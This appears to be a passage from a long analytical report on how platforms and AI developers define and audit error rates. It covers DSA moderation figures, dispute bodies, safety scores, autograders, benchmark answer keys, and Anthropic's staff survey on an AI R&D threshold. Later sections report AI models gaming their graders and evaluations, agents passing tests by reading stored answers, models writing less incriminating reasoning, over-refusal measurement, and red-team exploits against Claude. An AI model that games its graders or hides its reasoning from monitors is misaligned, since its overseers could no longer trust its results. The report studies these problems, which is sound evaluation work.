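This works only if a platform calculated all three ratios from the same cases. Snapchat can't have done so, because its figures give a share of 145%.

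If the others did, they tested their software on very different material. About 1% of YouTube's test cases broke the rules, which is plausible for a sample of everything people upload. At TikTok the share was 96%, so most of its test cases must have been posts that a person or software had already picked out.

Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, which is identical to TikTok's figure for recall. If the two figures are the same measure, TikTok's recall leaves out every violating video that both its software and its staff missed, as Meta's proactive rate does. TikTok (2025) had announced an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The fall to 91.8% under the new template probably comes more from a change of definition than from worse software.

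Accuracy means little when violations are rare. YouTube's software was right 98.9% of the time but caught only one or two in every thousand violating items. Software that never flagged anything would have been just as accurate. One possible reason for the low recall is that Google, YouTube's owner, counted only decisions that software made alone. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the previous half-year, explains that moderators may review what the software detects.

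Platforms must also give these ratios for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which could expose weak moderation in the less widely spoken ones. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### How Google defines an error

Google's report for the first half of 2025 predates the template, and it uses a different measure for almost every service.

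| Service | What Google counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | automated decisions that human reviewers judged wrong, in a random sample | 12% |
| Ads | automated decisions that a later human review overturned | 0.17% |
| Play | automated actions on apps reversed after a developer's appeal | under 1% |
| Shopping | moderation actions overturned on appeal | under 0.05% |
| YouTube | prevalence of videos that broke the rules | 0.14–0.15% (second quarter) |

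Maps has the worst figure, but it is also the most informative because Google sampled all user contributions and compared the software's decisions with people's, "assuming the human evaluation is the ground truth". This method can find mistakes that nobody complained about, including reviews that should have been removed but stayed up. Shopping's figure includes only mistakes that a seller appealed and Google then admitted. Sellers appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions, and Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed. The error rate is therefore under 0.05% if reversals are divided by all automated actions, or 71% if they are divided by closed appeals, but neither is the share of actions that were wrong.

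The labels for Maps may also vary in quality by language. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Greek and Norwegian to 72% in Maltese. Google listed no moderators working in Maltese on Maps, although it noted that reviewers sometimes use translation tools.

### What the auditors concluded

Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain when they can't reach one. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, compared the first two yearly rounds and found that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. Because each year's shares add up to 100%, they don't show how often auditors gave no opinion. KPMG adds that the Commission's investigations constrained the overall conclusions.

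The Act requires indicators of accuracy but doesn't specify how high they should be, so auditors need a benchmark, which the platform can supply. According to Holistic AI, which published the changes to the audit rules, an auditor with reservations about a platform's benchmark can still find the platform compliant and call the result "positive with comments". DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks in the first 19 companies' reports.

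So an auditor could accept Shopping's error rate if Google had counted its appeals correctly. But the same rules require auditors to check that published information has no errors or omissions that make it misleading. An error rate that leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed arguably fails that test.

Management also makes the first judgement of compliance. The YouTube audit report published by Google (2024) lists management's own determinations, including on the duty to report accuracy. The list marks the duty to tell users about outside dispute bodies as "not applicable". X's auditor rated the company's compliance with that duty "positive with comments" in 2025 but recommended no measures. X attributed the lack of recommendations to its existing processes, which it said the auditor had acknowledged.

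X used a tougher auditor, FTI Consulting, for its first audit. FTI gave X negative opinions on several duties, including how it managed risks to society, even though the Commission was already investigating X in those areas. X then changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The article describes FTI's opinions as a break with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did most of the early audits, were trying to establish. The switch doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI for its findings, but audit firms that want to keep their clients will have noticed it.

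### A second set of labels

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform, whose staff look at the post and decide for themselves. Nine such bodies existed when Eder, Russo and colleagues reviewed their early results in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Platforms cover the costs and must take part in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half were eligible, and the centre decided roughly 10,300. It assesses whether a platform's decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, so the platform still sets the rules even though an outside body does the grading.

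The centre ruled for the user by default in 7,378 cases because the platform did not supply the content. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases, overturning 1,714 decisions and upholding 1,193. The overturn rate is 59% if the defaults are excluded and 88% if they are counted as overturned decisions.

| Treatment of the 7,378 defaults | Decisions counted as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
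| Count them against the platform | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
| Count them in the platform's favour | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |

The centre stresses the 59% rate, the only one of these rates based entirely on someone reviewing the content. It could still be too low if platforms tend to hand over the cases they expect to win.

The overturn rate also varies by type of dispute. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of decisions to leave content up. For posts reported as hate speech and left up, it disagreed with TikTok 83% of the time, Instagram 74%, Facebook 61% and YouTube 58%. It overturned only 35% of account suspensions, but it could review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible cases.

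User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had received 8,749 cases by the time of its 2025 report and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and colleagues present these figures as evidence that moderation needs outside correction. Two of them work for User Rights and have some interest in showing that appeals succeed, because platforms pay dispute bodies fees for the cases users bring.

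### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. One in ten users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals, and one in 200 of the others does. That makes 500 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 51% of the appeals, about ten times the error rate of 5%. Dividing the 500 successful appeals by all removals, as Google does for Shopping, gives 0.5%, a tenth of the error rate.

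Disputes about posts left up are even less representative, because campaign groups search for such posts. Three such groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and the centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions. For the Slovak group digiQ the figure was 84%, mostly for hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. These cases are good evidence that moderation in Slovak is weak, but they don't show what share of all Slovak posts the platforms get wrong.

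Platforms also review complaints internally, and they often reverse themselves. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard tallied the official files for the second half of 2025 and found that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 90.3% at Google Shopping and 9.6% at YouTube. Outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of 7,770 disputes. Maynard suggests that this rate may be higher because stronger cases reach the outside bodies or because platforms are too lenient with themselves. A third possible reason is that the outside rate includes default decisions, which are made without a review of the content. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against platforms in 88% of disputes when defaults were included, close to Maynard's figure, but in only 59% of those where someone had looked at the content.

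### Whether platforms comply

Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. YouTube at first supplied nothing and argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards YouTube needed to share user data with it, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send content.

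User Rights found that platforms handled content in line with its conclusions in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. The 13% includes cases in which User Rights agreed with Meta, so Meta had nothing to change. Fewer than 7% of complainants against Meta got what they wanted.

A platform that rejects an outside body's decision can keep its original label. It must publish the number of disputes submitted to outside bodies, their outcomes and the share of decisions it implemented, but Article 21 doesn't require it to revise its own error rate.

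### Data access and the Commission's cases

Researchers could estimate error rates without relying on appeals if they could label a random sample of posts themselves. Article 40 gives them a right to some public data, and vetted researchers can apply for internal data. Public data can help them find violations that a platform missed, but checking precision requires the posts the platform removed, which are no longer public.

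The Commission has pursued several companies over researchers' access to public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers adequate access. This was its first final decision against a platform under the Act. In July 2026, it approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). It has also reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta on the same issue, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

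The same findings faulted the systems Meta provides for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make its complaint systems easily accessible, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). If more people complain as a result, Meta's reversal rate could change even if its moderation stays the same.

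The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, faults Meta for not properly assessing the severity and probability of harm from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission says the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the findings. According to leaked documents cited by Davy, Meta had estimated internally that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta said the leak gave a selective view.

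## Safety scores and benchmark answers set by AI developers

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick the test questions as well as grade the answers, whereas social media companies grade posts that their users wrote. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report of test results that includes rates of harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in its September 2026 card. Both companies also compare their models on public tests of ability, and OpenAI has paid for one of those tests and corrected another.

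### One safety score, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the model's harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered without helping with the harm. The rate was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer website. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November, but the September card describes its method in enough detail to trace how the score was produced.

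Anthropic's definition of harm starts with its Usage Policy, which publicly lists prohibited uses of Claude. The test covers 16 policy areas, but a policy can't settle every borderline answer. In one test case, the model declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic marked many such answers as harmful because of their practical detail, even when they discouraged drug use. It calls its grading "deliberately conservative" and wants to see a wide range of possible failures. A nurse at a needle exchange might have marked some of the same answers as good advice. How these answers are graded affects comparisons between models, since drugs account for most of the 1.67 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed the previous release, Claude Opus 5.

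Anthropic's policy also determined what counted as a failure when an outside firm did the testing. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known software flaws, and reported 11 possible breaches of its safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that its policy allowed the model's responses in all 11. In ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked innocent. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. Whether the four count as failures depends on whether one judges the answers separately or together.

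The card describes the prompts, which come in seven languages, but doesn't list them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's own safety policies. OpenAI chose its prompts differently, building the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The conversations resemble difficult ones from real use, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

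A set like this can also make new models look safer than older ones when they aren't. Suppose two models each give a bad answer to 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of requests that the older model got wrong, the older model scores 0% and the newer one about 95%, although they are equally safe. The real effect is probably much smaller, but OpenAI acknowledges it for its jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Earlier models score lower on those tests partly because OpenAI had the prompts designed to defeat them.

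OpenAI grades the answers with an autograder, typically a language model that scores another model's output against written instructions. According to OpenAI's *evaluations hub*, the autograder checks whether an answer is unsafe under OpenAI's policy and its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In its account of the harmful-request test, Anthropic doesn't identify the grader or reproduce the grader's instructions. Its policy experts read transcripts in each area and describe how the model's behaviour differs from its predecessor's, but the account gives no figure for how often they agreed with the grades.

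| Step | What Anthropic did | What the card lets an outsider see |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | applied its Usage Policy | the full policy, by a link |
| Prompts | chose harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages | the number of areas, the languages |
| Grading | marked borderline answers strictly | a few examples |
| Human check | had its policy experts read transcripts | a summary of their impressions |
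| Ratio | divided harmless responses by all responses | the formula and the results |

Anthropic has shown that more openness is possible by publishing its test of political even-handedness. The test contains 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides and uses a Claude model as the grader. Outsiders can rerun it with another grader and see whether they get the same result. Publishing harmful prompts is riskier, because developers could train on them and some might help people do harm.

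### Two results for the same model

Businesses use an API, or programming interface, to build their own products on the model. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. The model's harmless response rate differs greatly between the API and claude.ai.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
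| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last in the first column and nearly ties for first in the second. Its failure rate is about 11 times as high through the API (5.33% against 0.47%). Anthropic published both figures, although it could have advertised only the better one.

Old scores can change as well. In July, Anthropic gave Fable 5's rate on claude.ai as 98.51%. The September card gives 99.54% for the same model, which cuts its reported failure rate by about two-thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations. The revision did not favor the new release, Fable 5.1, which matches its predecessor's September score but would have beaten the July score by a full point. But the margins of error given with the two scores, 0.14 and 0.07 points, don't account for this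 kind of change.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmless response rate, so developers also measure unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts the model declined to engage with, is 0% for Fable 5.1 through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. Adding the system prompt cuts harmful answers from about 53 to 5 per thousand harmful requests but raises refusals from zero to three or four per thousand harmless ones.

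Anthropic decides which prompts are benign and what counts as declining. An answer that engages with the question but obscures the useful part with warnings might not count as declining. OpenAI says it looks for excessive or judgmental caveats as well as outright refusals.

Both of Anthropic's tests also leave out the classifiers that screen messages in the finished product, and those classifiers block some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges this for cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5. If a classifier blocks a programmer's harmless security question, that doesn't count toward the over-refusal rate, which stays at 0%.

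The same classifiers complicate independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged prompts never reached the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log. Evaluators who overlooked the log would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Evaluators also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, which is awkward for anyone whose test questions are secret.

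### How well autograders agree with people

Developers use autograders because people are slow and expensive. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement is lower on specialist work. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test based on professional tasks from 44 occupations, the automatic grader agreed with human experts on about 66% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on about 71%. When experts disagree this often, the ground truth depends partly on which experts the developer hired.

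Overall agreement is even less informative for safety tests, because harmful answers are rare. Like YouTube's moderation software, with 98.9% accuracy, a grader could score well and still miss nearly every harmful answer. A useful check would report separately how many of the harmful answers the grader caught and how many of the harmless ones it flagged.

Graders may also prefer answers that resemble their own. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 raised its own win rate by 10%, and an early Claude model raised its own by 25%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an article on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether graders also favor models trained on their answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained one model on each set. The two trained models then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet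 each judged which response was better.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

A near tie became a clear win when the judge changed. The article concludes that both judges were biased towards their own pupil, by 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. But both percentages come from the same gap of 93 responses (407 minus 314, and 489 minus 396), divided by different totals. Bias in either judge or both could explain the gap. To find out, people or a third model with no stake would have had to judge which responses were better.

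The judges in that experiment date from 2024. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a more recent account of failures, written by an engineer who spent months using language models to grade contract reviews and computer code. In one project, a second model repeatedly rewrote the grader's instructions and kept whichever version produced grades closest to reference scores on a five-point scale. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The grader then produced prose without ratings, and the software filled the gaps with a default score of 3. Because the human average was near 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty instructions as an improvement.

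In other projects, agents with a real pass rate of 68% scored 100% by reading stored answers, and the optimising model deleted correct rules to match one corrupted label. Wahi gained little from rewording the scoring guide over six rounds, and more from fixing the order in which the grader had to write its output.

Wahi also discloses that senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in the main test. The other 39 were scored by a model that had been tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Wahi argues against this arrangement in the rest of the paper. The projects were small, with 9 to 100 cases each, and all used a single family of models, so the failures are weak evidence of how often developers' autograders go wrong. But someone who saw only the falling error rate would have had no reason to suspect that the scoring guide was gone.

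### Training models to please the grader

Developers also use automatic graders in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a high score. If the grader rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants, the model may learn to produce what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and looked at which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. This is one run of one model, and safety training might weaken the tendency. Still, the result is a reason to doubt a safety score when the grader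 resembles the one used in training, because the model could have learned the grader's preferences along with, or instead of, the policy they were based on.

OpenAI looks for signs of two behaviors in the reasoning that its models write before answering. It uses "metagaming" for a model reasoning about how it will be graded, and "oversight gaming" for a model acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the card's discussion of these behaviors to stress that the measurements cover only what the model puts into words. Astra is also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A fall in recorded gaming could therefore mean that the model games its tests less or that it writes about doing so less often.

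### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The results did not consistently favour the tester's own models. In Anthropic's simulations, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. The Claude models did well on OpenAI's tests of whether a model obeys higher-ranking instructions, but less well on its jailbreak tests.

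The sharpest disagreement was over questions a model might be unable to answer correctly. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more false statements. OpenAI gave the Claude models credit for recognising their uncertainty but thought so many refusals made them less useful.

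Neither habit is better under every scoring rule. Suppose each of two models gets 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 50 |
| Declined | 70 | 10 |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 50% | 56% |

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the cautious model scores 15 − 15c and the bold one 40 − 50c. The cautious model wins when c is above 25/35, or about 0.71. c might be close to zero for someone looking for ideas to check later, but it would be far above one for someone checking a drug dose. The company that designs the test picks a value of c, even if it never writes one down. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic uses a net accuracy score for factual questions. Mythos 5.1, the version of the same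 model with looser safeguards, gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower.

Both companies cautioned against treating their 2025 results as an exact comparison. OpenAI found that its autograder had misjudged some jailbreak attempts, so people had to read transcripts before trusting a difference between models. Anthropic used its own models to conduct and grade many of the simulated conversations, and each company knew its own systems much better than its rival's. A competitor is a useful examiner because it has good reason to find faults. But each company still wrote the definitions for the tests it ran, and both could have missed a fault in an assumption they shared, such as what counts as harmful detail.

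### Who holds the answers to FrontierMath

These problems can also affect benchmarks, which are public tests of ability. Even when a question has a right answer, as in mathematics, someone has to write the answer down and decide who may see it.

The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that can take specialists hours or days, in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. The public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch also said that it was holding some problems back for independent checks and that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

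In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December score isn't evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different model in December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Even so, a developer with the answers can benefit without training on them, by trying many versions and settings on the test and announcing the best result.

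*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises a similar concern about Scale AI, which sells training data to developers, including OpenAI, and ranks their models on its own private leaderboard. The article proposes that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties. If this had been done when FrontierMath launched, contributors and readers would have known who was paying, but not what OpenAI did with the answers.

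### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source software projects and checks its repairs with hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. They found bug reports too vague to act on and tests that would reject a valid repair, for example because it used a different name from the original programmer's. OpenAI discarded about 68% of the tasks for these reasons and, with the benchmark's creators, published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's own GPT-4o scored 33% on this version, up from 16% on the original.

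By early 2026 the best models were solving about 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 that o3 often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests. Most of these tests required details of the solution that the bug report didn't specify, or checked for features it didn't mention. That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 had no faults. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall parts of the original fixes from training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's September card includes SWE-bench Pro and no longer lists SWE-bench Verified.

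### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 expert-written questions. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed. This filter makes a test hard, but it also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly appears to have failed.

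Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models can correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 and keeps 190 sound questions. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, provided no model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It searched the literature with its own AI system and had human experts review a sample of the results. It estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. If those answers were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71%. The exam's organisers had not required reviewers to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The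 organisers later had experts re-examine a sample and arrived at about 18% for the same fields. The difference between the two estimates shows that specialists can disagree even about what the literature has established.

### Developers as correctors

A developer that revises an answer key has an interest in the resulting scores. OpenAI's first revision of SWE-bench doubled its own model's score, and OpenAI abandoned the revised test when Anthropic's models were slightly ahead on it. Removing bad questions also tends to raise every capable model's score, which helps AI companies advertise progress.

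There is also good evidence for the charitable reading. Both of OpenAI's SWE-bench reviews found faults that others could check, and the second cast doubt on a benchmark that OpenAI itself had curated and promoted. Developers run a test many times with their strongest models, so they can see when those models keep giving the same answer and it is marked wrong. Some faults are visible only to the developer. For example, nineteen days after the Astra card came out, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on HealthBench, its own medical test, because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

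The main problem with these corrections is which tasks the developers choose to review. OpenAI's second review covered tasks that a strong model often failed, and such a review can find correct work that the tests rejected but not faulty work that they accepted. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks, but five of the passes are bad repairs that weak tests accepted and five of the failures are good repairs that strict tests rejected. The model's true score is still 80%. An examiner who checks and corrects only the failures will raise the reported score to 85%, even though each correction is justified. Checking a random sample of the passes as well would bring the estimate back towards 80%, and anyone with access to the model's repairs could do this.

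## The staff survey Anthropic used to judge Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of one of its junior researchers. Anthropic had made this a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it had promised stronger safeguards. It had no answer key to check its judgment against, as it would with a benchmark, even one whose key contains mistakes. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Most of the public detail about the questionnaire comes from *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

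### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

The AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that nobody would have time to assess the risks of each new model.

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out. A model that failed them could not be a competent researcher, while one that passed needed closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It scored 0.612 on a set of small research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule the threshold out. With an experimental setup, it also made one piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler, but Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer helped and called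 its case for ruling the threshold out "more tenuous than for any previous model".

At first, little depended on whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. A model over the threshold needed a level of security that Opus 4.6 already had, plus a written case that it would not do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had promised to write that case either way, to avoid relying on a difficult judgement about ability. But later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey to support a much stronger claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

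### The questionnaire

Anthropic asked staff whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, its grade for entry-level researchers, within three months, assuming modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through long tasks. It deliberately surveyed people beyond the model's heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people who use a model less may be worse judges of it. Anthropic did not set in advance how many yes answers would be decisive, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many, from most parts of the company.

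The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 was the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that their answers were one of the main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about the abilities of a drop-in L4 "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing led staff to understate what the model could do, but it rated the problem as minor and did not object to Anthropic stating the survey's purpose.

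The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

### Five answers that changed

Eleven of the 16 chose that answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted all five who had not answered "unlikely", because several had contradicted themselves, such as by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as 0 out of 16, and the Risk Report stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

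Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the threshold question and "was clearly answering something different". If so, that person's answer should have been counted as missing rather than negative. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in the summary of its original review. METR's updated review assumed that Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest", which the Risk Report had dropped from its description of the scaffolding improvements.

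Contradictory answers are a good reason to call someone back, but Anthropic is only known to have called people on one side. As with OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, a one-sided check corrects mistakes in only one direction. It would have missed an employee who thought the model had reached the threshold but ticked "unlikely" by mistake.

Anthropic said misunderstandings were common among the five staff members it contacted, which makes it more likely that some of the other 11 had misunderstood too. METR added that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think these follow-ups involved strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of them.

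### What 16 answers of "under 50%" can show

An employee who put the chance of a drop-in replacement at 0.1% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45%. The published result would have been the same whether all 16 employees thought 0.1% or all 16 thought 45%. A larger survey would not fix this, since 1,600 people ticking that box would leave the same range of possible estimates.

The "under 50%" option suited the question Anthropic first needed to answer, because it is a clear no if the threshold counts as met when a replacement is more likely than not. But it is far too coarse to support a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

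The small sample adds a separate uncertainty. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20 (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a share above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 answers, all of them no. Even then, Anthropic would know how rare the belief was among its staff, but not how likely it was to be correct.

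Anthropic could fairly reply that a catastrophe would take much more than replacing one junior researcher. Suppose there is a 45% chance of a drop-in replacement, a 10% chance that such a model could then automate research as a whole, and a 10% chance that this ends in catastrophe. The combined chance is 0.45%, which one might call very low. If the second chance is 50% instead, the combined chance is 2.25%. The survey deals only with the first chance. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific figure for the overall likelihood of harm from automated research.

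People may also be poor judges of what AI does for their own work. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity made it sceptical that staff could give calibrated answers, meaning answers whose stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. The survey's other results support that doubt, as staff estimates of their own productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Real differences between jobs must explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

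### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the Risk Report had shown this. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

Two of METR's objections went beyond the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it, since automated work on biological weapons, for example, could itself be dangerous. Anthropic had also considered only full automation. METR objected that progress could become dangerously fast even if people still chose the direction of research while AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

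METR based its agreement on other evidence. Anthropic privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. METR was ultimately persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

This is reasonable evidence about the model, but much of it did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. METR finished its review on 27 April, more than two months after the release. If Anthropic had been wrong about the model, people would have found out through those months of public use.

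### The terms of the review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and a small team there discussed the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review before publication and had a general right to veto it, but used neither power. METR was free throughout to say that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed a veto. A reviewer might still soften its criticism to avoid one, and METR wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a later METR study, covered AI agents inside four developers, none of which had a right to approve the report.

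METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against the people using it.

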